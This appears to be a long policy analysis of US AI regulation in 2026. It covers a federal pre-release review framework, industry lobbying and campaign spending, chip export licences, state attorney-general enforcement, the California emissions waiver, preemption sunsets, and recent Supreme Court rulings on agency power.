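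On June 26, while the controls on Anthropic were still in place, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The administration approved a general release on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

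### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing. Under its voluntary framework, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The final limit is much closer to what they wanted. Their pressure may have led to the change, but 30 days could also have been a compromise between agencies.

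The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the process, and NIST is only one of those they consult. The three lead agencies use classified benchmarks of hacking ability to decide which models it covers. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies may decline to take part and that the order relies on existing budgets. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, which makes the government a customer of the companies whose models it tests.

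The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records (Hale (2026), *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In November the White House's cyber office refused to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

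A month earlier, Conner (2026) had pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models the framework covered. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, is a critic of the administration, but a coalition of groups from the left and right has also demanded publication.

Some secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test would help attackers and let companies train their models to pass it. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether they face review. The administration has not explained why it could not do this.

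### Capture, political control or caution?

The industry as a whole did not want the government to decide when it could release products, so the June order was not a favour to it. If the department was wrong, it was too harsh or arbitrary, whereas critics of preemption usually fear that a national regulator will be too lenient.

There is a good case that the officials' caution was reasonable. Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities, people had reported ways around its safeguards, and the department restored access in stages. The Center for American Progress concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Just Security adds that, without broader safety rules, the department may have had no tool except private letters to individual companies.

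The process makes this harder to believe. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said officials had hired none of the experts such decisions require and called the result "almost vibes-based" (PYMNTS).

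There are also signs of political control. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and the two sides were fighting in court. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the end of the controls as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration, which suggests their dispute went beyond a security flaw. Officials treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, since they took away a product already on sale. But OpenAI, which had better relations with the administration, still had to wait 12 days for approval, not much less than the 18 days that the controls on Anthropic lasted.

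The best explanation is probably that a politically controlled department with few experts and no published standard is handling a real security concern. The department is still at risk of capture, because when one secretary can approve or delay each release without giving reasons, every company has a strong motive to please that secretary and the president.

### How companies try to influence AI policy

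For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences it. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which researchers depend on company money, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Seven mentioned the industry's prestige among officials, and seven mentioned its influence on the media.

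The experts were mostly concerned about capture that leaves AI with weak rules or none. The study records what 17 people believed before the second Trump administration, so it cannot show how often any of these methods worked. But it provides a useful list of methods to look for. Lobbying is the easiest of them to count, but the experts mentioned another method more often.

The companies' federal disclosure filings give these totals.

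| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | About $3.1 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | About $26 million |

Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, and the filings do not list its AI spending separately. The two AI companies' spending rose more than tenfold in two years but remained far below that of the established technology firms. The filings also omit much of the advocacy that Wei and colleagues describe, such as a chief executive's dinner with the president.

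### Campaign money

Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that favours one national framework over state laws, started in August 2025 and said it raised $125 million that year. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main fundraising group. Companies evidently want to influence state governments too. Meta set up its own groups for state elections, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on them.

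Public First, on the other side, supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million, twice CAISI's annual budget. Brad Carson, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded Public First. Carson, a prominent critic of preemption, therefore leads a campaign that an AI company has helped pay for, though he opposed preemption before the donation.

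The news outlet Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that industry-funded campaign groups did poorly in the midterm elections and pro-safety groups did well. It found little sign that the issue of AI decided votes outside some local races, so the pro-safety groups may have won mostly because Democrats did.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, these figures prove intent and effort but do not show that the spending changed a policy. The same companies and investors lost when the Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. Donations to a president are harder to assess, because the White House could do a donor a favour without a vote or written explanation.

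### People who move between industry and government

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's chief AI adviser when the administration issued its December 2025 order against state AI laws, and he championed the order. The New York Times counted at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI among his investments. Sacks disputed the article. The White House had granted him ethics waivers. His colleague Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Kratsios came from Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

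Officials also leave government for the AI industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025 after signing the institute's testing agreement with the company. No evidence has emerged that the prospect of a job affected the agreement, and the institute signed one with OpenAI on the same day.

Industry experience does not always make an official lenient. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, is one of the field's most outspoken researchers on the danger of AI takeover. His case, like Tom Wheeler's at the FCC, suggests that a person's career is weak evidence of how they will regulate. A ban on hiring from the industry would also exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

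The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has a clearer conflict of interest. In autumn 2026 the White House said that Trump had commissioned the council to report on AI's risks. Sacks and Kratsios chair it, and the members Trump appointed in March include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. This is close to what Wei and colleagues' experts meant by agenda-setting, because people with large investments in AI will help decide which risks the president hears about. Trump has asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not said how it will check that they do it.

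### The chip licences

The best evidence that industry pressure has changed the Commerce Department's policy on AI comes from chip exports. In April 2025 the department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restriction and met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. That December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

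The chip export decision meets more of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than the treatment of Anthropic does. Both parties had supported keeping advanced chips from China, but a company openly campaigned for an exception and the policy soon moved in its favor. The government's share of the revenue also gives it a financial interest in approving sales, although the money would not fund the department the way bank fees fund the OCC.

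The H20 decision has other explanations. Lutnick linked it to negotiations over Chinese rare-earth minerals, and Sacks argued that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The president also made the decision, so Nvidia may have won over the White House without capturing the department. The result for the companies is much the same, because the secretary serves at the president's pleasure and will carry out his decision.

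### One company against another

Stigler expected companies to use regulation against their competitors, and AI companies and their allies already accuse each other of this. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Anthropic denied this, and the frontier laws it supported exempt small companies.

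The June order raises the opposite suspicion, that a rival might have turned the government against Anthropic. OpenAI and xAI stood to gain when Anthropic's models disappeared, and each had a wealthy leader who had given large sums to Trump's side. But no public evidence shows that either company asked for the order, and the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later hurt OpenAI. The suspicion cannot be settled because the department's secrecy means a rival's complaint would leave no public trace.

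The framework may favour large companies even if nobody intended it to. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large developers have seen the framework, while officials largely left out developers who publish their models for anyone to download. Companies that know the rules can prepare for them, while others may face unexpected delays. Publishing the threshold would remove most of this advantage without revealing the tests.

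### Can only a federal agency do the job?

Supporters of federal regulation argue that states could never build the expertise this work demands. Testing a model for hacking or weapons knowledge requires access before release, specialists whom AI companies are also trying to hire, and secret information about what attackers can already do. A state could demand access by law and perhaps hire a few specialists, but it could not match the NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks. IFP argues that CAISI should track AI continuously so that new abilities do not surprise the government, as those of Mythos did.

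This argument is strong, and Britain has shown that a national government can fund such an institute properly. But the argument supports a well-funded federal tester more clearly than it supports preemption. A federal agency could share its findings with the states, as the July FRONTIER Act would partly allow, and leave them free to write stricter rules. The process under the executive order is instead closed, and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* contrasts it with NIST and CAISI, civilian bodies whose work used to be public.

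The James Madison Institute opposes any federal power to block AI model releases. It warns that such a choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for whichever administration inherits it, and prefers voluntary testing. But voluntary testing depends on companies' cooperation, and by summer 2026 the administration was already deciding when models could be released, with no law limiting the practice. A statute could at least require the government to publish its reasons and allow appeals to the courts.

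Expertise also costs money that Congress has not yet provided. Roll Call reports that Obernolte's separate bill to put CAISI into law would authorise funding for it. The July FRONTIER Act would give its new office far more power than CAISI but no general budget.

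## Which safeguards have worked, and how often states have acted as a check

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue AI companies in federal court for breaking the federal rules. Congress has given them similar power in more than twenty laws since 1976 (Chopra and Frotman 2025, *State Enforcement as a Federal Legislative Tool*), so there is a record of how they use it. The power matters most where preemption is broad. A state can enforce a federal law even in a field where it can no longer apply its own (Lemos 2011, *State Enforcement of Federal Law*). It can then sue more often than the federal agency does, or ask a court to read the law differently.

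### How often states enforce federal law

State attorneys general make sparing use of their power to enforce federal consumer protection laws. Widman and Cox (2011), in *State Attorneys General's Use of Concurrent Public Enforcement Authority*, studied sixteen laws that grant this power and found "measured use" and close cooperation with federal agencies.

States were slowest to start enforcing in health privacy. In 2009 Congress let state attorneys general sue over violations of HIPAA, the federal law that protects medical records. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, Congress hoped that fifty times as many enforcers would make hospitals and insurers more careful. Two years later only two attorneys general had used the power. *State attorneys general not leaping to embrace HIPAA enforcement*, by the pseudonymous privacy blogger Dissent (2011),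 noted that experts blamed the newness of the law, tight budgets and competing priorities. The experts also thought that some states were suing under their own privacy laws instead.

Children's privacy followed a similar course. The 1998 federal law does not let parents sue, so the states are the only check on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to a LexBlog post, state enforcement picked up only in recent years, with cases from New Mexico, New York, Washington and New Jersey. In the best-known case, New York and the FTC jointly obtained $170 million from Google in 2019 over data that YouTube had collected from children.

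The most precise figures concern consumer finance. Since 2010 the states have been able to enforce the law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Chopra and Frotman, who were running the bureau when they wrote their article, count about fifty state cases under it, compared with about 350 that the bureau brought between 2011 and January 2024. Every state joined two of the fifty, but only 23 states took part in any of the others. The bureau was a partner in fifteen of the state cases.

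Chopra and Frotman consider this a success, though they had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Some of their examples support it, such as Tennessee's suit against a company that sold solar panels on credit when federal agencies had barely begun to look at such loans. Chopra and Frotman also explain why the total is low. State officials bring many cases under state law that could rest on federal law, because they know the state's procedures better and may expect a friendlier hearing from a state judge. Preemption would remove the option of using state law. The record under federal laws alone therefore understates what attorneys general do now, but it may be a fair guide to what they would do if they had only federal law.

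### How the totals change with the method of counting

In *State Attorneys General & Privacy*, a study for EPIC, Bernstein and Frascella (2025) searched the press releases of 56 attorneys general, including those of Washington, D.C., and five territories, for privacy cases between 2020 and 2024. They defined privacy broadly, including robocalls, data breaches and addictive app design. The number of cases per office varied by a factor of fourteen.

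| What counts as one | Total, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|
| All cases against one company for the same conduct | 162 |
| Each case or settlement | 222 |
| Each state's part in each case or settlement | 1,206 |
| The same, plus public letters and investigations | 2,328 |

The average office brought fewer than one case a year if the five-year total is 222, and took part in about four a year if it is 1,206. The larger figure makes the states look more than five times as active, but it counts each participating state separately, so a fifty-state settlement adds fifty even if lawyers in two or three offices did most of the work. *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions* (Dishman, 2019) describes how states join cases that others have already built. States acting alone brought about four-fifths of the 222 cases, so smaller states are not simply waiting for a coalition, but the work is uneven.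 A 2019 study by Mattera and Baggaley, quoted by Open Casebook, counted more than 7,600 cases by attorneys general since 2000, about half of them from Massachusetts, New York, Connecticut and Missouri.

Only six of the 222 cases concerned algorithms or automated systems, but the number is rising. The law firm Troutman counted twelve actions on AI in early 2026 alone (*State Attorney General Enforcement*, 2026), although it may define the subject more broadly than EPIC does.

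### Suing companies and suing the government

States jointly sue both companies and the federal government. *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions*, a page by the National Association of Attorneys General, reports 25 to 35 joint settlements with companies a year. These coalitions are usually bipartisan. Their model is the 1998 settlement in which the tobacco industry agreed to pay a total of $206 billion to nearly all the states. States have since used the same approach against opioid makers and social media platforms.

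Joint suits against the federal government are far more partisan. Bloomberg Government's *States Versus Trump* reports that attorneys general suing a president typically join with others from their own party. Texas led many of the suits against President Biden, and California has led many of those against President Trump. The political scientist Paul Nolette says each side favours state or federal power depending on which serves its goals. Farnsworth and Linford, drawing mostly on Nolette's database of these suits, count 160 during Trump's first term. The Maine Monitor reports 133 for the whole Biden administration and more than 100 for the first eighteen months of Trump's second term.

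An AI agency that went easy on companies would therefore face lawsuits mainly from states governed by the other party. The companies would have to worry about states governed by either party, as OpenAI has found.

The suits against the federal government also take time and money. California had filed or joined 67 of them within fifteen months of Trump's return to office. Chris Toth, a former head of the attorneys general's association, told Bloomberg Government that state lawyers were paying less attention to ordinary enforcement and more to their voters' political wishes.

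These figures don't measure how often a state stopped a harm that a federal agency had ignored. Counting such cases would require establishing what the agency knew in each one and why it held back. A recent banking case would belong in that count. In January 2025 the CFPB sued Capital One, accusing it of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest. The agency's new leadership dropped the suit in February, and in May New York's attorney general sued over the same accounts. The case adds only one to a total of hundreds, but it is the kind of state action that defenders of state power have in mind.

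The case would have been harder to bring under a law that put the federal government in control. The consumer finance law lets a state sue while the CFPB is suing the same company, and a federal appeals court confirmed this in Pennsylvania's suit against the student loan company Navient. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a federal case would suspend the state's, and a binding federal settlement would end it.

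### When states fail

States sometimes fail to act, or act badly. In 2011, 48 states had not yet used their new health-privacy power. Arizona let Uber test self-driving cars with almost no supervision. Broad consumer protection laws let attorneys general act against new technologies, but they also leave room for bad cases. Horton (2026) discusses this problem in *The Use and Misuse of Consumer Protection Enforcement Authority*.

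The most troubling example is from Texas, where a state official used consumer law against a company's critic. In 2023 Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, reported that advertisements on Elon Musk's platform X had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, opened a consumer protection investigation of the group and demanded its documents. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order stopping him, because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. No evidence has emerged that X asked for the investigation.

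Democrats have also overreached. Washington State's attorney general sued the thrift-store chain Value Village over how it described its links to charities, and in 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that the suit violated the company's freedom of speech. The state had to pay $4.2 million in legal fees.

The Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that some state suits begin with private lawyers who will take a share of the winnings, and that some concern conduct a federal agency already regulates. It concedes that such cases are the exception. In *State Enforcement of National Policy*, a study of securities law, Rose argues that letting states and a federal agency enforce the same law can make up for a captured agency, but can also duplicate costs, distort national policy and blur who is accountable for it. The record supports that view. State enforcement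 is an irregular check, strongest in a few large states, so a good federal law would make use of it but not depend on it.

### California's waiver and Volkswagen

The federal Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission limits for new cars but lets California apply for a waiver. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant it unless the state's rules are weaker overall than the federal ones, the state does not need them, or they are inconsistent with the Act. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's rules, but only without changes. Manufacturers therefore never face more than two standards, and California keeps the staff and laboratories to write and test its own rules.

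Those laboratories proved their worth in the Volkswagen scandal.

1. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on the road. They also tested the cars in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's clean-air agency.
2. In the laboratory two Volkswagens met the limits. On the road they emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.
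3. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and in December 2014 recalled the cars to update their software.
4. In May 2015 the California agency tested repaired cars and found that they still failed.
5. That summer California and the EPA refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. On September 3 the company admitted that its software detected when a car was being tested and turned the pollution controls up.

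About 11 million Volkswagen diesels worldwide had software that cheated emissions tests. Outside researchers found the discrepancy between test and road emissions, and the EPA had the authority and equipment to do what California did. But the EPA had approved these cars for years, and California's engineers checked whether Volkswagen's repair had worked. California's stricter limits hardly mattered, since the cars broke the federal ones too. The state was an effective check because it had its own test equipment and could keep the cars off the market. The other 49 states had lost that ability in 1967 and played little part until the penalty stage.

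The safeguard depends on the federal government's willingness to grant waivers. The EPA refused California a waiver for greenhouse gases in 2008 and granted it in 2009 after a change of president. It withdrew part of a later waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022, again after a change of president.

In 2025 Congress went further and cancelled three waivers, one for a rule ending sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035 and two for rules on trucks. Republicans used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress strike down a recent agency rule by simple majority and forbids the agency to issue a similar one. The Government Accountability Office had concluded that a waiver is not a "rule" under that law, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. The Senate passed the resolutions anyway, by 51 votes to 44 on the car rule, and Trump signed them on June 12.

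California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had misused the law. The law bars courts from reviewing actions taken under it, which makes the states' case harder. In August the largest truck makers sued to get out of a 2023 agreement to follow California's truck rules whatever happened to the waivers, and the Justice Department sided with them.

Supporters of the vote made a serious argument that the waiver was meant for smog, and that a rule phasing out petrol cars in California and the states that copy it comes close to making national policy. But the same procedure could have cancelled a waiver that exposed a fraud. In AI, a waiver would do little until some state could test models. If Congress wanted to copy the arrangement, it would have to fund a state laboratory as well as allow one, and write the waiver into the statute so that a simple majority could not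 cancel it.

### Preemption with an expiry date

The June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. In at least two comparable cases, Congress set an expiry date, or sunset, on preemption, and the temporary bar became permanent. A sunset may therefore limit the damage from bad preemption less than it appears to.

In 1996 Congress barred the states from regulating several parts of credit reporting, such as how quickly a credit bureau must investigate an error and what duties banks have when they supply it with information. Starting on January 1, 2004, states would have been allowed to pass stricter laws, as long as each law stated that it was adding to the federal one. Lenders argued that a national credit market needed uniform rules, and in December 2003 President Bush signed a law that made the bar permanent.

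In return, the 2003 law entitled everyone to a free credit report each year, a right that seven states had already created, and let victims of identity theft put a fraud alert on their files. The deadline forced the industry to bargain in Congress, though it did not give the states their power back.

In 1998, Congress placed a three-year moratorium on new internet access taxes and appointed a 19-member commission to work out a lasting policy. The commission did not reach the two-thirds majority it needed to make a formal recommendation. Congress extended the ban in 2001, let it lapse for about 13 months, renewed it in 2004 and 2007, and made it permanent in 2016. A few states that already taxed internet access could continue at first, but they had to stop in 2020. Congress did not replace the state taxes with a federal rule, so the states could bargain only over the next extension.

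Two cases are too few to prove a rule, and Congress may have been right on the merits both times. But there is reason to expect the pattern, because by the time a bar expires, companies have organised themselves around it and can describe its end as a sudden new burden, while the states have no working laws to point to.

Bullock doubts a three-year bar for a different reason, the speed at which AI changes. He was writing in November 2025, and three years earlier ChatGPT had not yet been released. He suggests that a two-year bar on narrowly defined subjects might be short enough for lawmakers to keep learning from what the states do.

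How Congress words the bar may matter as much as how long it lasts. The 1996 law would have accepted only state laws enacted after the deadline, so no state could have had one ready. The June AI draft would have stopped states from enforcing their laws but not from passing them, so a state could have passed a law that took effect the day the bar ended. Such laws would have made expiry a real prospect and given Congress a reason to offer something in exchange for an extension. The July bill would remove that option because it bars states from adopting the laws at all and has no expiry date.

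### Displacing only what a federal rule replaces

Bullock's main proposal is that preemption should be only as broad as the federal policy that comes with it. If Congress protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required frontier developers to publish safety information, it could displace state laws on those two subjects, including the matching sections of California's SB 53, and no others. A more comprehensive federal scheme could justify displacing more, but a federal law on frontier model safety would not justify displacing state laws on self-driving cars.

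He allows one exception, which is that Congress may decide nobody should regulate something, as it did with air fares, if it does so deliberately and already understands the subject. He objects to barring state laws now on the promise of federal rules later, because Congress has less reason to write those rules once state laws are barred.

Bullock thinks a proposal by Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, comes close to the right balance. It would create a federal transparency law somewhat stronger than the states' and, for three years, preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Bullock finds the mental health category much too broad, since Ball seems to have meant only laws about AI used as a therapist. The pricing and discrimination categories also seem to conflict with Bullock's principle, because a transparency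 law provides no substitute for a state ban on discrimination.

Matching would have prevented the result in *Mensing*, where patients lost their right to sue over generic drugs and got no other remedy. It would also have narrowed the OCC's 2004 rules, which displaced state laws on licences and escrow accounts along with those on abusive loans. But it would not have saved Vermont's labelling law for genetically modified food, because Congress replaced it with a far weaker law on the same subject. Matching limits which subjects the states lose, but only a federal floor, like the one in the November revision of the FRONTIER Act, limits how much protection people lose within those subjects.

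The July bill meets Bullock's standard in the subjects it covers, because it displaces state rules only where it has rules of its own. But it doesn't meet the standard in the companies it covers, because it also shields developers too small to have any federal duty to publish a safety framework. Congress could fix this with one sentence that preempts a state requirement only for companies that have to meet the corresponding federal one.

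### Money, staff and public advocates

Other safeguards work inside the federal agency. They aim to stop capture from happening, whereas state enforcement can only make up for it.

The CFPB has the strongest protection for its funding. Congress let it draw money from the Federal Reserve each quarter, up to a limit, so that banks could not cut its funding by lobbying the committees that write the annual budget. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But independent funding does not protect an agency from a director who wants it to do less, a problem the arrangement's designers had not planned for. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that it needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the limit almost in half.

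Limits on staff moves from regulators to the firms they oversee are a narrower safeguard. In 2002 the OCC's chief examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington took a senior job at the bank. Senate investigators reported in 2004 that he had earlier advised against action over its weak controls on money laundering. Congress then made senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they had recently supervised. The rule imposes little burden and removes the most obvious temptation, to go easy on a bank in the hope of an immediate job there. It is less clear whether that temptation usually affects decisions. A 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later joined firms defending clients against the agency had, on the whole, been tougher in their cases. Lawyers can impress future employers by being tough. The July bill sets no waiting period for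 the evaluators who inspect AI companies. A one-year wait would suit them, but a longer ban could drive away the few people with the right skills.

A public advocate is an official with a budget and staff to argue the consumer's side before a regulator. Many states have one for electricity, gas and telephone rates. Public advocates address a recurring concern in Carpenter and Moss's work on capture, that the agency hears mostly from the companies. Their national association, NASUCA, won *NASUCA v. FCC* in 2006, which stopped the FCC from taking phone-bill rules away from the states. An ordinary customer would have been unlikely to pay for that lawsuit over a few dollars a month.

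The federal record is worse. In 1978 Congress authorised an Office of Public Participation at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale electricity, but the commission did not open it until 2021. The July FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness because it sets no deadline for licensing the first independent evaluator. A safeguard that the agency must set up itself needs a deadline and somebody who can sue if the agency misses it.

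### Court review after *Loper Bright*

Courts can overrule a captured agency, and since 2024 they have had more freedom to do so. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, herring fishermen objected to paying for the federal observers on their boats, and the statute did not clearly say who had to pay. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, judges would have accepted the agency's answer if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive but need not follow it. If Congress has clearly left a matter to the agency, the court makes sure the agency stays within the limits Congress set.

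The Supreme Court's 2024 Loper Bright decision, which ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, would have weakened the OCC's position in 2004, when judges tended to accept its reading of the banking laws. Agencies now have less room to preempt state law by interpretation, which is also why the FTC's theory about truthful AI outputs is unlikely to succeed. But the ruling restrains agencies that protect the public just as much, and a court relied on it to strike down the FCC's net neutrality rules. If Congress wants the Commerce Department to decide what counts as a "loss of control" under an AI law, it has to write that into the statute. Otherwise, the first company penalized can ask a judge to define the term.

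A more serious limit is that courts rarely review an agency's decision not to act, and leniency mostly takes that form. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to act against the use of unapproved drugs in executions, and the Supreme Court held that courts normally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. So a driver who had known about GM's faulty ignition switches in 2007 could not have forced NHTSA to investigate them.

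The main way for states to get around this is to ask the agency for a new rule and go to court if it refuses. Massachusetts and other states did so over greenhouse gases, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the EPA had not given a lawful reason for declining to regulate them. The majority gave particular weight to the states' right to sue because they had surrendered some of their own powers to the federal government. The EPA still took no firm action until a new president took office in 2009. Winning such a case makes an agency explain its decision, but seldom achieves more if the agency's leaders are unwilling to act.

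A federal AI law could improve on this by giving states an express right to petition the regulator for an investigation or a stricter safety standard, with a deadline for its response and review in court. This would add little burden, and it would let states challenge the kind of regulatory inaction that *Heckler* generally shields from judicial review.

### Commissioners after *Slaughter*

For most of the twentieth century, Congress tried to keep regulators independent by putting commissions in charge and barring the president from firing commissioners without good cause, but that protection is now largely gone.

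Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, in March 2025, and she sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from being dismissed without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them. Under this reasoning, an agency uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against private parties or sues in the government's name.

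The *Slaughter* ruling decided only the FTC's case, but dozens of commissions have similar protections against removal, which are now unlikely to survive. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep the protection for Federal Reserve governors. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the founders had believed "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference", according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

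Commissioners' loss of protection from removal increases the risk of capture, though the effect is easy to exaggerate. A company that wants leniency from a commission can now concentrate on the White House, which can replace a commissioner who resists. But protection from removal did not always prevent industry influence. Members of the Civil Aeronautics Board had this protection, and by 1971 the board had kept new trunk airlines out for 33 years. Presidential control also lets voters hold somebody responsible, at least when the president's orders are public.

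An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department would never have had this protection from removal, but Congress might still want to give it to the official who runs the testing. The Court did not settle whether Congress may protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, who might therefore qualify. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* casts doubt even on the older rulings that allowed such protection.

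According to the same analysis, Congress can still require the Senate to confirm an official, which the July bill does not mention. It can also set a quorum, so that a commission cannot act with too few members, or require a supermajority vote, so that at least one member from the minority party has to agree. The FTC shows why these safeguards matter, because its two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, proposed preempting state AI laws.

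A supermajority rule would be a sensible check on decisions to preempt a state law or release a company from its duties. But if the rule also applied to an emergency order against a dangerous model, the members most sympathetic to the company could block the order.
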